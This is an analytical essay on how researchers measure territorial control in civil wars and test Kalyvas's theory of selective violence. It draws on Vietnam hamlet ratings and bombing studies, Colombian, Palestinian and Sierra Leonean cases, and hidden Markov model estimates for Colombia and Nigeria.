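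A Defense Department task force, the Vietnam Special Studies Group, sorted hamlets into categories instead of averaging the answers. It used about ten of the answers, and its categories included government control, Viet Cong control and influence by both sides. Some categories were for hamlets where evidence of the Viet Cong "vetoed" a finding of government control, so that a new school, for example, could not make up for a guerrilla cell.

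### Where the killing and bombing happened

In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009), Kalyvas and Kocher used the hamlet data to test the five-zone theory. As the theory predicts, the insurgents used selective killing mainly where they had predominant but not full control. Government and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly where the insurgents had the most control. Violence was less common in the middle of the scale, where control was most contested.

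The advisers had never heard of the theory, but their ratings partly depended on the violence, because terrorism lowered a hamlet's grade. Kalyvas and Kocher found that insurgent killing was concentrated in hamlets one step short of full insurgent control. If the grading method had produced this pattern, the killing should have been highest in the hamlets with the worst ratings.

A more serious worry is that advisers could hardly enter a hamlet under full insurgent control, so they might never have heard about an execution there. That could explain why recorded killings drop at the insurgent end of the scale. It is less likely to explain the low violence in the middle, the theory's boldest prediction, because officials could still enter those hamlets. The bombing data don't have this problem because they come from pilots' reports after each mission.

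Kocher and colleagues report that aircraft bombed fully insurgent-controlled hamlets about ten times as often as fully government-controlled ones, and about four times as often as the most contested ones. They treat this bombing as indiscriminate because it could target a Viet Cong area but not individual Viet Cong supporters within it.

### What bombing did to control

Kocher and colleagues then asked whether the bombing helped the government win hamlets back. They followed more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. They used one part of the score, an index of Viet Cong military presence and activity, rather than the overall letter grade, so schools and clinics did not affect the result. The index has five levels, from full government control to full insurgent control, in the same order as Kalyvas's zones. They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one bombing mission struck within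 two kilometres of its centre.

The table, calculated from the reported numbers, shows which hamlets American aircraft bombed in September and how many were under moderate or full insurgent control in December.

| Control in July 1969 | Hamlets | Bombed in September | Insurgent-controlled in December, if not bombed | Insurgent-controlled in December, if bombed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full government | 1,103 | 1% | 1% | 0% (of 10 hamlets) |
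| Moderate government | 2,865 | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Contested (middle level) | 3,161 | 8% | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate insurgent | 2,237 | 10% | 50% | 61% |
| Full insurgent | 709 | 41% | 84% | 92% |

In every row except the first, where only ten hamlets were bombed, the bombed hamlets were more likely to end the year under insurgent control. This does not show that bombing caused the difference, because commanders may have sent aircraft to places where the government was already losing, for reasons the July rating did not capture.

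Kocher and colleagues used several methods to address this. In one, they matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, terrain, wealth and earlier levels of control, both in the hamlet and in its district. Among hamlets that were contested in July, bombing lowered the chance of moderate government control in December by about 9.5 percentage points and raised the chance of moderate insurgent control by about 8 points. Among hamlets already under full insurgent control, it raised the chance that they would remain so by about 13 points.

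Another, less convincing attempt uses control in July and August to predict the bombing in September, and then uses that predicted bombing to explain control in December. This works only if, after accounting for control in September, the earlier control was linked to December's only through the bombing. In one version of the model, any bombing moves a hamlet 9.2 points towards the insurgents, on a scale whose ends are only 4 points apart. The direction may be right, but an effect of that size is impossible.

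In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) make a related objection, that past insurgent control is unlikely to meet the assumption this method needs. They found a better source of variation in the rating system. The computer calculated a security score from 1 to 5 (most secure), but rounded it to a whole number before printing. Air Force planners used the printed score as one factor in choosing targets for their weekly missions. A hamlet at 3.49 appeared as a 3, and one at 3.51 appeared as a 4, although there was almost no difference between them.

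Hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to be bombed in the following period, which let Dell and Querubin compare them with hamlets just above it. The two groups had been similar before the computer scored them. Falling below a cutoff also had no effect during a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them. This makes it unlikely that hamlets below the cutoffs were going to get worse anyway.

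Their estimates compare no bombing with the average amount in their sample:

- The chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad rose by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 percent.
- The chance that the Viet Cong's political organisation was active rose by 25 points.
- The chance of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians rose by 9 points.
- The chance that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points.
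- Access to primary school fell by 16 points, and participation in noncommunist civic organisations fell by 13.

These effects are large, with the insurgents able to do more and the government less. Strictly, they apply only to hamlets near the cutoffs, not to every hamlet that came under attack. Dell and Querubin found similar patterns in opinion surveys and separate military records, so a quirk in the advisers' answers is unlikely to explain the effects.

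The study also shows that using a measure of control to choose targets can affect later scores. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next quarterly score and made further bombing more likely. Two similar hamlets could end up with different levels of security because one had started at 3.49 and the other at 3.51. An analyst who later treated their scores as a neutral record of the war would miss the scores' effect on the bombing.

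### Reasons to report progress

Advisers were judging districts they had been sent to help pacify, and their superiors wanted evidence that the war was going well. An adviser could inflate a grade without lying, by giving a borderline hamlet the benefit of the doubt or accepting the word of a Vietnamese district chief who had his own career to protect. Critics argued, some of them during the war, that the ratings favoured the American side. Among these critics, Kocher and colleagues cite Race, whose indicator of control requires much stricter evidence.

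The 1970 questionnaire seems to have been designed with some of these problems in mind. Advisers had to state whether their information came from the district, the village or the hamlet itself, and whether the district chief agreed with their answers. One option was strong disagreement because the chief was more optimistic. These questions could help analysts spot weak reports but not fill in the missing information. When Vietnamese officials took over the reporting in 1972, they were assessing their own government's success.

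Kocher and colleagues reply that general inflation of the ratings should not affect their findings because they only compare hamlets with each other. They add that different agencies collected the ratings and the bombing records, and that officials who wanted to look good were unlikely to invent evidence that their bombing had failed.

This is a good defence of the bombing study if the inflation did not vary with the bombing. For instance, if advisers assumed that any hamlet the Air Force had attacked was full of insurgents, bombing would appear to increase insurgent control even where nothing had changed. Dell and Querubin's other sources make that less of a worry.

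Rating errors could still distort national totals. In July 1969, about 39 percent of the hamlets in the study were rated at one of the two government-controlled levels. If a third of those at the moderate level were really contested, the true figure would have been about 30 percent. Such an error would make the 39 percent figure wrong, though the comparison between bombed and unbombed hamlets might still hold.

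### Before and after Tet

At the end of January 1968, about a year after the hamlet ratings began, Viet Cong and North Vietnamese troops attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam during the Tet holiday. The scale of the attack did not prove the ratings false, because a hamlet could be under firm government control in December and still have enemy battalions march past it in January.

The original scoring was badly suited to warning of such an attack. Insurgent forces from outside the hamlet were only one of the 18 indicators. A hamlet with an E for outside forces and an A for everything else would score 86, which is still an A. The description of a B hamlet did require the destruction of insurgent bases within six hours' travel. But a hamlet could fail on that point and still score well overall, and troops could come from further away.

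A fall in the grades after Tet would also have been ambiguous, because the insurgents might have moved into a hamlet or the government might have pulled its troops out to defend a town. Both would leave people less secure, but only the first would mean that the insurgents had taken control.

The later ratings show the government gaining ground. Kocher and colleagues report that the share of hamlets at the two insurgent-controlled levels fell from 29 to 24 percent between July and December 1969. By the second half of 1971, most hamlets had shifted to government control. Evidence from the communist side supports the direction of this change. A Viet Cong campaign in the autumn of 1969 had little success. In captured documents, communist commanders in the South, who had no reason to make American advisers look good, expressed frustration at how well the government's pacification programme was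 doing.

That makes it unlikely that the improvement was pure invention, though it doesn't confirm the exact percentages. It also seems to conflict with Race's view that the war in Long An had been decided by 1965. Perhaps the government had lost the political contest there, and American troops then gave it control it could not have kept alone. If so, Race could have been right about who would win without the Americans even if the later ratings of hamlet control were accurate.

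### What the fall of Saigon proves

In the spring of 1975 the North Vietnamese army invaded with regular divisions and tanks, and on 30 April it took Saigon. Many people have treated this as conclusive evidence that the hamlet ratings were wrong, reasoning that a government in control of most of the countryside could not have lost the whole country in a few weeks.

South Vietnam lost to an army that came largely from outside the places the advisers had rated. Nearly all the questions concerned conditions in a hamlet or its village, such as who came at night, who collected taxes, and whether the chief slept at home. Even if every answer had been accurate, nobody could have worked out from the answers how many divisions North Vietnam could send south, or whether South Vietnamese soldiers would hold a front line against them. In 2021, good local ratings would likewise have been a poor guide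 to how long the government in Kabul could survive.

The defeat is therefore weak evidence that the ratings were inflated. As an invented example, say someone thinks the ratings were equally likely to be broadly accurate or badly inflated, and that the invasion had a 70 percent chance of succeeding if they were accurate and a 90 percent chance if they were inflated. After Saigon falls, the probability that they were inflated rises from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent. The evidence is weak whenever the invasion was likely to succeed either way.

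The timing of the data weakens the test further. American forces withdrew in January 1973, and the last hamlet data are from January 1974, fifteen months before the war ended. No grades exist from just before the invasion to compare with what happened.

The defeat is evidence against using the ratings to predict that the state would survive, and against reading a high grade as proof of loyalty. A hamlet could deserve its A because soldiers were nearby and officials slept there, yet obey someone else soon after those soldiers left. The advisers could not tell from their questions about participation and self-help projects how residents would behave under a different army.

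Comparing hamlets during the collapse would test the ratings more fairly than the date Saigon fell, which is consistent with both accurate and inaccurate ratings. If the ratings were accurate, insurgents living in the hamlets should have played little part in taking over those rated A and a much larger part in those rated D or E. If local insurgents emerged in equal numbers everywhere, the advisers had missed them.

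## Barrancabermeja, the West Bank and Gaza: where the zones predicted badly

Results from the Vietnam hamlet ratings agreed with Kalyvas's theory, and so, with exceptions, did those from his Greek villages. The theory assumes that when an armed side dominates a place, its supporters there feel safe enough to inform, and it kills the people they name. Later researchers graded control in a Colombian city and in the West Bank and Gaza, where some of the armed sides had other ways of learning names. In both places, one side killed selectively in areas its enemies dominated, where, by Kalyvas's reasoning, it should have had few informers.

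### A city that changed hands

Barrancabermeja is an oil-refining city on the Magdalena River in north-east Colombia. In the late 1990s two leftist guerrilla groups, the ELN and the FARC, controlled several of its neighbourhoods. Between 1998 and 2003 right-wing paramilitaries took over the city with the active consent of the state's security forces, according to *Disorder and Everyday Life in Barrancabermeja*. The paramilitaries count as incumbents because they were allied with the state, and the guerrillas count as insurgents. Crimes of War (2001) put violent deaths in 2000 at 700 in a city of 250,000, or about one resident in 360. The centre could look calm while the two sides fought over the outskirts.

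Vargas (2009), in *Urban Irregular Warfare and Violence Against Civilians*, applied Kalyvas's model to this takeover, from 1998 onwards. He compared areas within a single city, where places with different levels of control could be within walking distance of each other. One of the model's predictions was correct. Violence shifted from indiscriminate to selective as the fighting went on, especially on the incumbent side.

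The model did worse at predicting where each side would kill. In his review of the study, Kalyvas reports that paramilitary violence was fairly selective in areas the paramilitaries controlled or nearly controlled, as he would have expected, but also in areas the guerrillas nearly controlled. Guerrilla violence was selective where the guerrillas had little control and where the two sides had roughly equal control. By Kalyvas's reasoning, informers should have kept quiet in both of these kinds of area.

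Vargas found that the paramilitaries got their intelligence mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides. In the model, fear of retaliation keeps residents of a guerrilla-dominated neighbourhood from informing, because the guerrillas can reach them. A former guerrilla under paramilitary protection runs much less risk by talking, wherever the people he names live. His information will go out of date as people move and the guerrillas recruit new helpers, but until then the paramilitaries can use it in neighbourhoods where they have no informers.

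The guerrillas killed far fewer people, and Vargas offers two explanations. The paramilitaries hardly needed collaborators in guerrilla areas, so the guerrillas had few to kill. The guerrillas also relied more on kidnapping people and seizing their property than on murder, so counting only homicides misses much of their coercion.

The paramilitaries, by contrast, killed more people in areas they already controlled than the model can explain. Vargas links some of these deaths to smuggling stolen petrol and running protection rackets. The paramilitaries killed others in "social cleansing", the murder of people they considered undesirable, or to enforce their new rules of conduct. A man killed for breaking those rules may never have helped the guerrillas, and his death was not meant to deter others from helping them.

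Vargas's later research casts doubt on the economic part of this explanation. His doctoral thesis, *Explaining violence against civilians* (2010), examined the wider Middle Magdalena region in 1996–2004, where the violence killed nearly 2,000 civilians and displaced more than 110,000 people. He found no evidence that economic motives contributed significantly to the violence. Smuggling could still account for some deaths in a few neighbourhoods, but social cleansing and rule enforcement now look like the better explanations, since both are ways of governing an area.

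The regional research also supports his point about informers. Summarising it in *Explaining violence against civilians in the Middle Magdalena Valley, Colombia (1996-2004)*, Vargas reports that fewer than 5 percent of the killings were unintended. Across 43 municipalities, both sides were more likely to kill civilians where their enemy had been active before. But his interviews and visits suggested that civilians had not played a major part in choosing the victims, whereas in Kalyvas's account of Greece neighbours often chose them.

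Differences between neighbourhoods other than control may also have affected where violence happened. Vargas found that social and economic conditions and the segregation of the city helped predict its location. In a segregated city, a contested neighbourhood may also be poor, which makes it harder to tell whether contestation or poverty made it dangerous. Kalyvas had largely avoided this problem in the Argolid, where people in neighbouring villages often had similar lives.

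### Israel and two Palestinian factions

In the West Bank and Gaza, Israel, as the occupying power, is the incumbent, and the Palestinian factions are the insurgents. In *Violence and control in civil conflict*, Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi (2011) studied the conflict from 1987 to 2005. When they pooled the violence of both sides, the results fitted Kalyvas's theory well: selective violence was more frequent and more intense where one side was dominant but lacked full control. When they separated the violence by zone and perpetrator, the results fitted much less well. Palestinian violence still matched the theory, but Israel used selective violence more often where Palestinians had greater control.

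An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose there are 50 selective killings: 15 where Israel dominates, 5 at parity and 30 where Palestinians dominate. The pooled figures show the two peaks Kalyvas predicts, with few killings at parity. But if Israel carried out 20 of the 30 killings in the Palestinian-dominated areas, the weaker side there did most of the killing, and Hypothesis 4 is wrong. Data on where people died would not reveal this without data on who killed them.

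The result also depends on how well the grading followed events on the ground. The Oslo agreements of the 1990s divided the West Bank into three kinds of area, which are a convenient but incomplete guide to control. Palestinian authorities were responsible for civil affairs and security in Area A. In Area B they ran civil affairs while Israel kept overall charge of security, and in Area C Israel was responsible for security and most civil matters. Shalakany's *Violent Jurisdictions* reports that Area A made up about 17.2 percent of the West Bank in 2001. It adds that the agreements also divided jurisdiction by function and by person, which means that two people on the same road could answer to different authorities.

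The Oslo areas reflect what negotiators agreed, which may differ from actual control on the ground. In 2002 Israeli troops reentered most of the main West Bank cities, but the legal boundaries of Area A stayed the same. Anyone who used those boundaries to measure control would count killings by Israeli forces in cities where they were deployed as killings in Palestinian-controlled territory. That mistake would produce the kind of anomaly that Bhavnani and colleagues report, so a convincing test needs control ratings that change when troops move.

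To explain the anomaly, Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi (2011), in *Three Two Tango*, built a computer simulation with three armed sides of unequal strength instead of two similar ones. Miodownik and Choi (2011) list it as a NetLogo model, a kind of program in which simulated individuals follow rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern. It produced three predictions that differ from Kalyvas's:

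- The strongest side's selective violence will be concentrated in areas that weaker sides control.
- Weaker sides will use less selective violence, because they are less able to get civilians to collaborate.
- Where the three sides are at parity there will be little selective violence, mostly by the strongest.

They then tested these predictions on Israel and two rival Palestinian factions, Fatah and Hamas, from 2006 to 2008. Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, and areas of incomplete Israeli control were not prone to it. Areas of mixed control had moderate levels of selective violence, mostly committed by Israel. The simulation correctly predicted who would be responsible there, but it predicted low levels of violence.

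This is better evidence than a simulation alone, and a similar Israeli pattern appears in the data for 1987–2005. But both periods come from the same conflict, which the researchers had in mind when they built the model. A war elsewhere between one strong side and two weak ones would be a harder test.

| Who dominates the area | Selective killing in Kalyvas's theory | Barrancabermeja | West Bank and Gaza, 2006–08 |
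|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | By incumbents | By paramilitaries, with some selective guerrilla violence | Israel not prone to it |
| Neither side | Little or none | Guerrilla violence selective near parity | Moderate, mostly by Israel |
| Insurgents | By insurgents | Paramilitaries also killed selectively | Israel more likely to use it |

### What the two cases have in common

Kalyvas's model assumes that an armed side learns whom to kill mainly from people who live nearby. In Barrancabermeja, the paramilitaries had former guerrillas to inform them, and Bhavnani and colleagues attribute Israel's additional selective violence to the quality of its information. Kalyvas adds that detailed knowledge of a place may spread well beyond its residents when a conflict is long or territory often changes hands, and suggests that cities may make this easier.

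City life cannot be the whole explanation, because Kalyvas also describes a rural exception. In an unpublished 2012 paper, Rex Douglass found that the government in Vietnam directed its selective violence disproportionately at contested and partly insurgent-controlled places, where villagers should have been afraid to inform. Communities that gave more information suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence. Douglass argues that a credible threat of random attack can make people inform despite the risk from the insurgents. In the terms of Kalyvas's model, keeping quiet is no longer safe, so villagers have to weigh that danger against the risk of retaliation.

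Unequal power matters because a side with plenty of soldiers, prisons and aircraft can do more of this than a weak one. But the model can also fail when the two sides are equally strong. *Rebel Violence Against Civilians in Sierra Leone* (Grieco 2016), a master's thesis, divides a war between two poorly equipped sides into nine periods of relatively stable control. The rebels used selective violence only very close to their base. Their other violence did not follow the theory either, perhaps because the government could not protect anyone who turned to it. Kalyvas's argument that random killing drives people to the enemy only works if the enemy can offer them some safety.

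The third armed side is a different problem because it affects the scale as well as the theory. On a scale from incumbent to insurgent, a neighbourhood where Israel has a fifth of the control and Fatah has the rest would get the same rating as one where Israel has a fifth and Fatah and Hamas have two fifths each. But in the second neighbourhood, supporters of either faction might inform on the other, and the two factions might kill each other's members. Kalyvas's usual defence is that only two sides tend to fight in any one place, which may be true in some neighbourhoods but cannot be assumed in all.

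Zhukov (2026) also tries to explain who does the killing. In his account, a single conflict can have places where both sides hold back, places where both escalate, and places where only one attacks civilians. He calls territory contested if two or more armed groups claim authority over its people and none has a monopoly on legitimate force. Because that definition is based on rival claims to rule, it could cover a town that one group controls almost completely in practice.

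### Kalyvas's reply

Kalyvas responded to these studies in 2012 by agreeing to relax several assumptions. Armed groups may get information from sources other than local civilians, and more than two may fight in one place. They may differ in how they are organised and in the kinds of violence they use, and they may kill for reasons other than deterring defection. He presents these changes as refinements to a simple model and asks researchers to specify more carefully when it applies, for instance whether cities differ from the countryside.

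The reply is reasonable, but some of its concessions weaken the theory more than others. Counting kidnappings as well as murders doesn't change the theory's logic, but allowing outside information changes its main prediction, because control was supposed to determine where informers would talk and therefore where people would die. If an armed group can buy, capture or intercept the names it needs, its level of control in a neighbourhood no longer shows whether it can kill selectively there.

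A more limited theory might apply only to armed sides that depend on local civilians for information. The Palestinian factions' violence fitted Kalyvas's predictions, which supports this version. But the Colombian guerrillas used violence selectively near parity and even where they had little control, which counts against it. Researchers would also need to establish which sides depend on local informers before looking at the killings. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure by assuming that a side had another source of information.

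### When armed groups choose their level of control

*Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa 2025), a discussion paper from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, develops the theory differently, beginning with a simpler version in which the armed group decides whether to kill. The group's control of a place, α, ranges from 0 to 1. A disloyal civilian gains *r* if he helps the rival and survives, and loses 1 if he is killed. The group loses *s* if his defection succeeds, and a further *c* if it kills an innocent person instead of him. It identifies the right person with probability *p*, which the paper sets equal to α.

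The civilian defects if his expected gain is at least as large as his expected loss:

(1 − α) × r ≥ α, which means α ≤ r / (1 + r)

The group kills its suspect if the expected loss from doing so is smaller than the loss from letting him go:

(1 − α) × (s + c) < s, which means α > c / (s + c)

Killing therefore happens only between these two limits, and only if *c* is smaller than *s* × *r*. If *r* is 4, *s* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3, the limits are 0.6 and 0.8. Below 0.6 the group is too likely to kill the wrong person, and above 0.8 nobody defects. Someone with an *r* of 4 cares more about helping the rival than about staying alive, which fits Kalyvas's remark that only a few highly committed people defect under dominant control. If *r* were below 1, all the killing would happen where the group has less than half the control.

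The two failures come from setting *p* equal to α. Suppose information from former guerrillas gives the paramilitaries a 0.7 chance of finding the right person in every neighbourhood. With the same values for *r*, *s* and *c*, the paramilitaries will kill in all of them, even where their control is only 0.2. If that chance rises to 0.9, nobody defects and the killing stops. In this altered model, places with the same control rating can be violent or quiet depending on what the armed group knows.

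Kikuta and colleagues keep the link between control and information but drop the assumption that control is set outside the model. To do this, they add political scientist James Fearon's theory of war as a failure of bargaining. An armed group can fight for all of a place or agree, openly or tacitly, to take a share of it. They cite the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, where the government militia ruled by day and the Viet Cong collected taxes at night. They also report that 34 percent of transfers of territory in Africa between 2019 and 2023 were non-violent, according to ACLED, a project that records armed conflict.

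An armed group that shares a place with its rival avoids a battle, but it may have to kill defectors to keep its partial control. The group fights for full control if that has better prospects than killing civilians, and otherwise accepts partial control and kills. So partial control and killing occur together partly because both are more likely where killing works. Kikuta and colleagues conclude that simple statistical comparisons, including Kalyvas's own, exaggerate the effect of partial control on killing. The exaggeration should be smaller in the Argolid, where control depended largely on the terrain, than in wars where armed groups could easily divide territory between them.

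The new model limits the original theory more than it supports it. It shows the conditions under which the theory is consistent, but it makes partial control a less reliable sign of danger, and it does not explain how an armed group gets names from territory its enemy dominates. The model also treats battle and killing civilians as alternatives, which doesn't fit Barrancabermeja very well. Vargas concluded that armed groups in the region used violence against civilians to extend their control, so killing was one of the ways they took territory.

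### A correct rating and a wrong prediction

Guerrillas could dominate a neighbourhood even if paramilitaries could find and kill a particular person there. Kalyvas's rule for zone 4 allows for occasional night visits by incumbent fighters. The guerrillas could live there, move freely and make people comply, and still fail to stop a car that came in for ten minutes. The neighbourhood would then be correctly rated 4, even though the prediction that only insurgents kill selectively there would be wrong.

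Race's indicator makes the difference easier to see, because the researcher has to specify which event the controlling side is supposed to prevent. In a given month, the guerrillas might have a 95 percent chance of keeping paramilitaries from setting up a post in the neighbourhood, but only a 60 percent chance of preventing them from killing anyone there. The first figure shows who governs the neighbourhood, while the second shows how safe its people are from the other side. Kalyvas's theory links the two through local informers, who supply the names of people to kill, so the link doesn't hold when the names come from somewhere else. A researcher who inferred control from the killings could have wrongly concluded that the paramilitaries held parts of Barrancabermeja that the guerrillas still ran.

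## Estimating control from records of attacks

Kalyvas interviewed Greek villagers, and the US Army had an adviser in each Vietnamese district, but in most civil wars nobody rates control village by village. Researchers usually have only a list of attacks, taken largely from news reports, that gives the date, place and armed sides for each one. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden keeps one of the most widely used lists, which includes an event only if somebody died in it. The program still updates the list, and *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) documents version 26.1.

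The number of attacks in a place does not show who controls it, because a village can be quiet under either side. In *Territorial control in civil wars* (2020), the political scientist Therese Anders therefore infers control from the mix of terrorism and ordinary guerrilla fighting that rebels carry out in an area. Her 2019 working paper of the same name contains the full tables, though some of the numbers may have changed before publication.

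### What tactics reveal

Rebels who hold an area can ambush patrols there, raid army posts and retreat among people who will hide them. Where they have to operate in secret, they can still plant bombs and assassinate people. Anders argues that rebels prefer fighting soldiers when they can, because terrorism alienates civilians whose help they need and wins them no territory. The mix of attacks in an area therefore suggests which side is stronger there, the government if most are terrorist attacks and the rebels if most are clashes with soldiers.

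She calls ambushes, hit-and-run raids and small battles with government forces "conventional" attacks. An attack counts as terrorism if it is meant to send a political message to a wider audience, does not directly target the state's military strength and falls outside legitimate warfare, for instance because the victims are noncombatants.

Nigeria provides some support for the idea. After the army recaptured Boko Haram's strongholds in 2015, the Islamist group turned from fighting for territory to suicide bombings. Anders also compared a map of control from that year with the attacks of the following two weeks. The conventional fighting clustered in contested areas and along the edges of rebel-held land. The terrorist attacks were in government territory, apart from a few near the border with Cameroon.

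The argument applies only where rebels are much weaker than the government, since strong rebels have little need for terrorism. Anders counts 37 conflicts between 1997 and 2011 in which the rebels had at most half the government's strength.

Kalyvas's theory can lead to the opposite reading of the same event. He expects insurgents to kill civilians selectively in zone 4, where they dominate. If they shoot a suspected informer there and leave his body in the square as a warning, the killing could meet the definition of terrorism, and Anders's method would count it as a sign of government strength. This would matter little if the news seldom reported such killings, or if clashes with soldiers greatly outnumbered them. But in a zone 4 village where insurgents kill informers and the army rarely comes, the method could wrongly indicate that the government is the stronger side.

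### The parts of the model

Anders turns this argument into estimates with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of unobserved conditions from a sequence of observed signs. Here the hidden condition is control and the signs are attacks. "Markov" refers to the assumption that control this month depends on control last month but not on anything earlier.

The hidden states are the five zones. Anders numbers them from full rebel control to full government control. The table below uses Kalyvas's numbers, which run in the opposite order.

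She divides the country into hexagons at least 0.25 degrees across, or about 28 kilometres at the equator, and estimates control in each one every month. A hexagon of that size covers nearly 700 square kilometres, almost twice the area of the median Vietnamese district, so a "contested" cell may contain no contested village. Smaller cells would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer recorded attacks, which are rare even in active wars. Anders, Xu and colleagues (2017) noticed this difficulty when they first sketched the method in *Measuring Territorial Control in Civil Wars Using Hidden Markov Models*.

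Each cell gets one of four labels for the month: quiet, more terrorism, more conventional fighting, or similar amounts of both. Anders chooses among the last three by comparing the cell's attacks of each kind with the number expected across the country in that month.

Two sets of probabilities connect the labels to the zones. Emission probabilities give the chance of each label if the cell is really in a given zone. Transition probabilities give the chance that a cell in one zone will be in the same zone, or in each of the others, a month later.

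| True zone | Chance of staying there next month | Likeliest change | Quiet | More terrorism | Similar amounts | More conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full government | 37.5% | To zone 3 (47.5%) | 60% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 5% |
| 2. Dominant government | 12.5% | To zone 1 (62.5%) | 5% | 60% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 3. Parity | 5% | To zone 2 (85%) | 5% | 17.5% | 60% | 17.5% |
| 4. Dominant rebel | 15% | To zone 2 (50%) | 5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 60% |
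| 5. Full rebel | 25% | To zone 4 (50%) | 60% | 5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Researchers often use an algorithm to find the probabilities that best fit the observed signs, without needing to know the hidden states. They can also learn the probabilities from cases where the states are known. Anders built her model because data on control were scarce, so she had no such cases, and she set the emission probabilities by judgement. The 60 percent figures reflect how far she trusts attacks as a guide to control. In choosing them, she also assumed that violence occurs at parity, where Kalyvas expects little selective killing.

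She based the transition probabilities on the changes Kalyvas recorded in his Greek villages, adjusted so that every change has at least a 2.5 percent chance. This is the least convincing part of the model. If a cell has a 37.5 percent chance of staying in zone 1 each month, full government control lasts 1.6 months on average. That is a strange starting assumption for Bogotá, though it may be realistic for Greek villages in the last year of a foreign occupation. Kalyvas's figures also describe changes from one of his periods to the next, and those periods were not necessarily a month apart.

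### Attacks nearby and attacks last month

A battle one kilometre outside a cell is still evidence about the cell, and a bombing on the 31st is still relevant on the 1st. Anders therefore doesn't simply count the attacks inside each hexagon during each month. She gives every attack a weight based on its distance in kilometres from the cell's centre, *d*, and another based on its age in months, *a*:

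distance weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 + 0.35*d*))

age weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−8 + 2.5*a*))

Anders gives each attack a weight for distance and a weight for age, multiplies the two, and adds up the results separately for terrorism and conventional fighting. The distance weight is 0.97 at 10 kilometres, 0.5 at 20 and 0.15 at 25. The age weight stays close to 1 for two months, then drops to 0.62 at three months and about 0.12 at four.

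Suppose a bomb went off this month 10 kilometres from the centre of a cell, and a battle took place three months ago 25 kilometres from the centre. The bomb gets a weight of 0.97. The battle gets 0.15 for its distance times 0.62 for its age, or 0.09. Anders treats weights below 0.1 as zero, so the battle isn't counted.

The weights make neighbouring cells resemble each other, because one attack can count in several of them. But the model still estimates control in each cell separately, so rebel control of all six surrounding hexagons has no direct effect on the estimate for the one in the middle. Anders and colleagues considered a model that links the hidden states of neighbouring cells, which would fix this but is much harder to compute.

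### A worked example

A version with two states, government and rebel control, is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that:

- at the start, either side is equally likely to be in control;
- each month there is a 0.9 chance that control does not change;
- a month is terror-heavy with probability 0.7 under government control and 0.2 under rebel control;
- every other month is mostly conventional, which has probability 0.3 under the government and 0.8 under the rebels.

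The attacks are mostly terrorist in the first month and mostly conventional in the next two. After the first month, the probability of rebel control is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.22

Before using the second month's attacks, the model allows for a change of control. The rebels may have been in charge and stayed, or the government may have been in charge and lost the area: 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.28. The conventional attacks then raise the figure:

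(0.28 × 0.8) / (0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.3) = 0.51

The same two steps for the third month give 0.73.

| Month | Attacks | Rebel control, before counting the attacks | Rebel control, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly terrorist | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Mostly conventional | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Mostly conventional | 0.51 | 0.73 |

One conventional month does not outweigh the evidence from the month before, so the odds are about even. If the chance of no change were 0.5 instead of 0.9, last month's control would not help us estimate this month's, and the probability would already be 0.73 in the second month.

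Anders uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most probable history of a cell over the whole period instead of updating month by month like this. In the example, there are eight possible histories. The most probable, at 48 percent, is that the rebels were in control all along. Government control throughout has a probability of 23 percent, and a rebel takeover after the first month has 18 percent. The most probable history therefore has the rebels in control in the first month, although the month-by-month probability of rebel control for that month was only 0.22. The terrorism in that month is 3.5 times as likely under government control, but a government-held first month then requires a change of control, which is nine times less likely than no change.

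Using later events to reinterpret earlier ones makes sense for a historian but is less helpful for mapping a war in progress, because next month's attacks may change this month's estimate. Showing only the single best history also leaves out how uncertain it is. In the example, the map would show three months of rebel control without indicating that this history was slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

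### Colombia and Nigeria

Anders applied the model to two wars. In Colombia she mapped control between the government and the FARC guerrillas from 2006 to 2017 in 851 cells. She left out the thinly populated Amazon and Orinoco regions because she suspected that many attacks there went unreported. In north-east Nigeria she mapped the Boko Haram insurgency from 2008 to 2017 in 942 cells.

She checked the Colombian estimates against forest loss. The FARC had limited logging in its strongholds, partly to stay hidden from government aircraft. When it disarmed after the 2016 peace agreement, criminal groups with less interest in limiting logging moved in. If the estimates are right, forest loss in 2016 should have been more likely in the cells that shifted most towards government control.

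A shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (full rebel control) to 1 (full government control) raised the predicted chance of deforestation in a cell from 5.6 to 9.1 percent. The evidence is thin because only 51 cells lost forest that year, and the estimated effect is only about twice its standard error, which barely passes the usual test for statistical significance. Loggers may also have moved in because the fighting had stopped, regardless of who had been in control. In that case, a cell that the two sides had contested evenly until 2016 would show the same pattern as a FARC stronghold.

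For Nigeria, Anders built a second set of control ratings from ACLED's records of armed groups capturing places or setting up bases. She measured how similarly the two methods ranked the cells, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The yearly figures were between 0.21 and 0.35. Her original estimates showed more full rebel control and less contestation than the ACLED ratings, but they also showed Boko Haram's large losses in 2015 and 2016.

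Those correlations are weak, and it is hard to know which method is at fault. Anders thinks the ACLED ratings probably understate Boko Haram's control in 2014, when, according to news reports, the group held about 15 localities. Both sets of estimates also depend on reports of the same fighting, so they could agree and both be wrong. The estimates are good enough to show that Boko Haram gained territory until 2014 and then lost much of it. I would not rely on them to determine who ran a particular town in a particular month.

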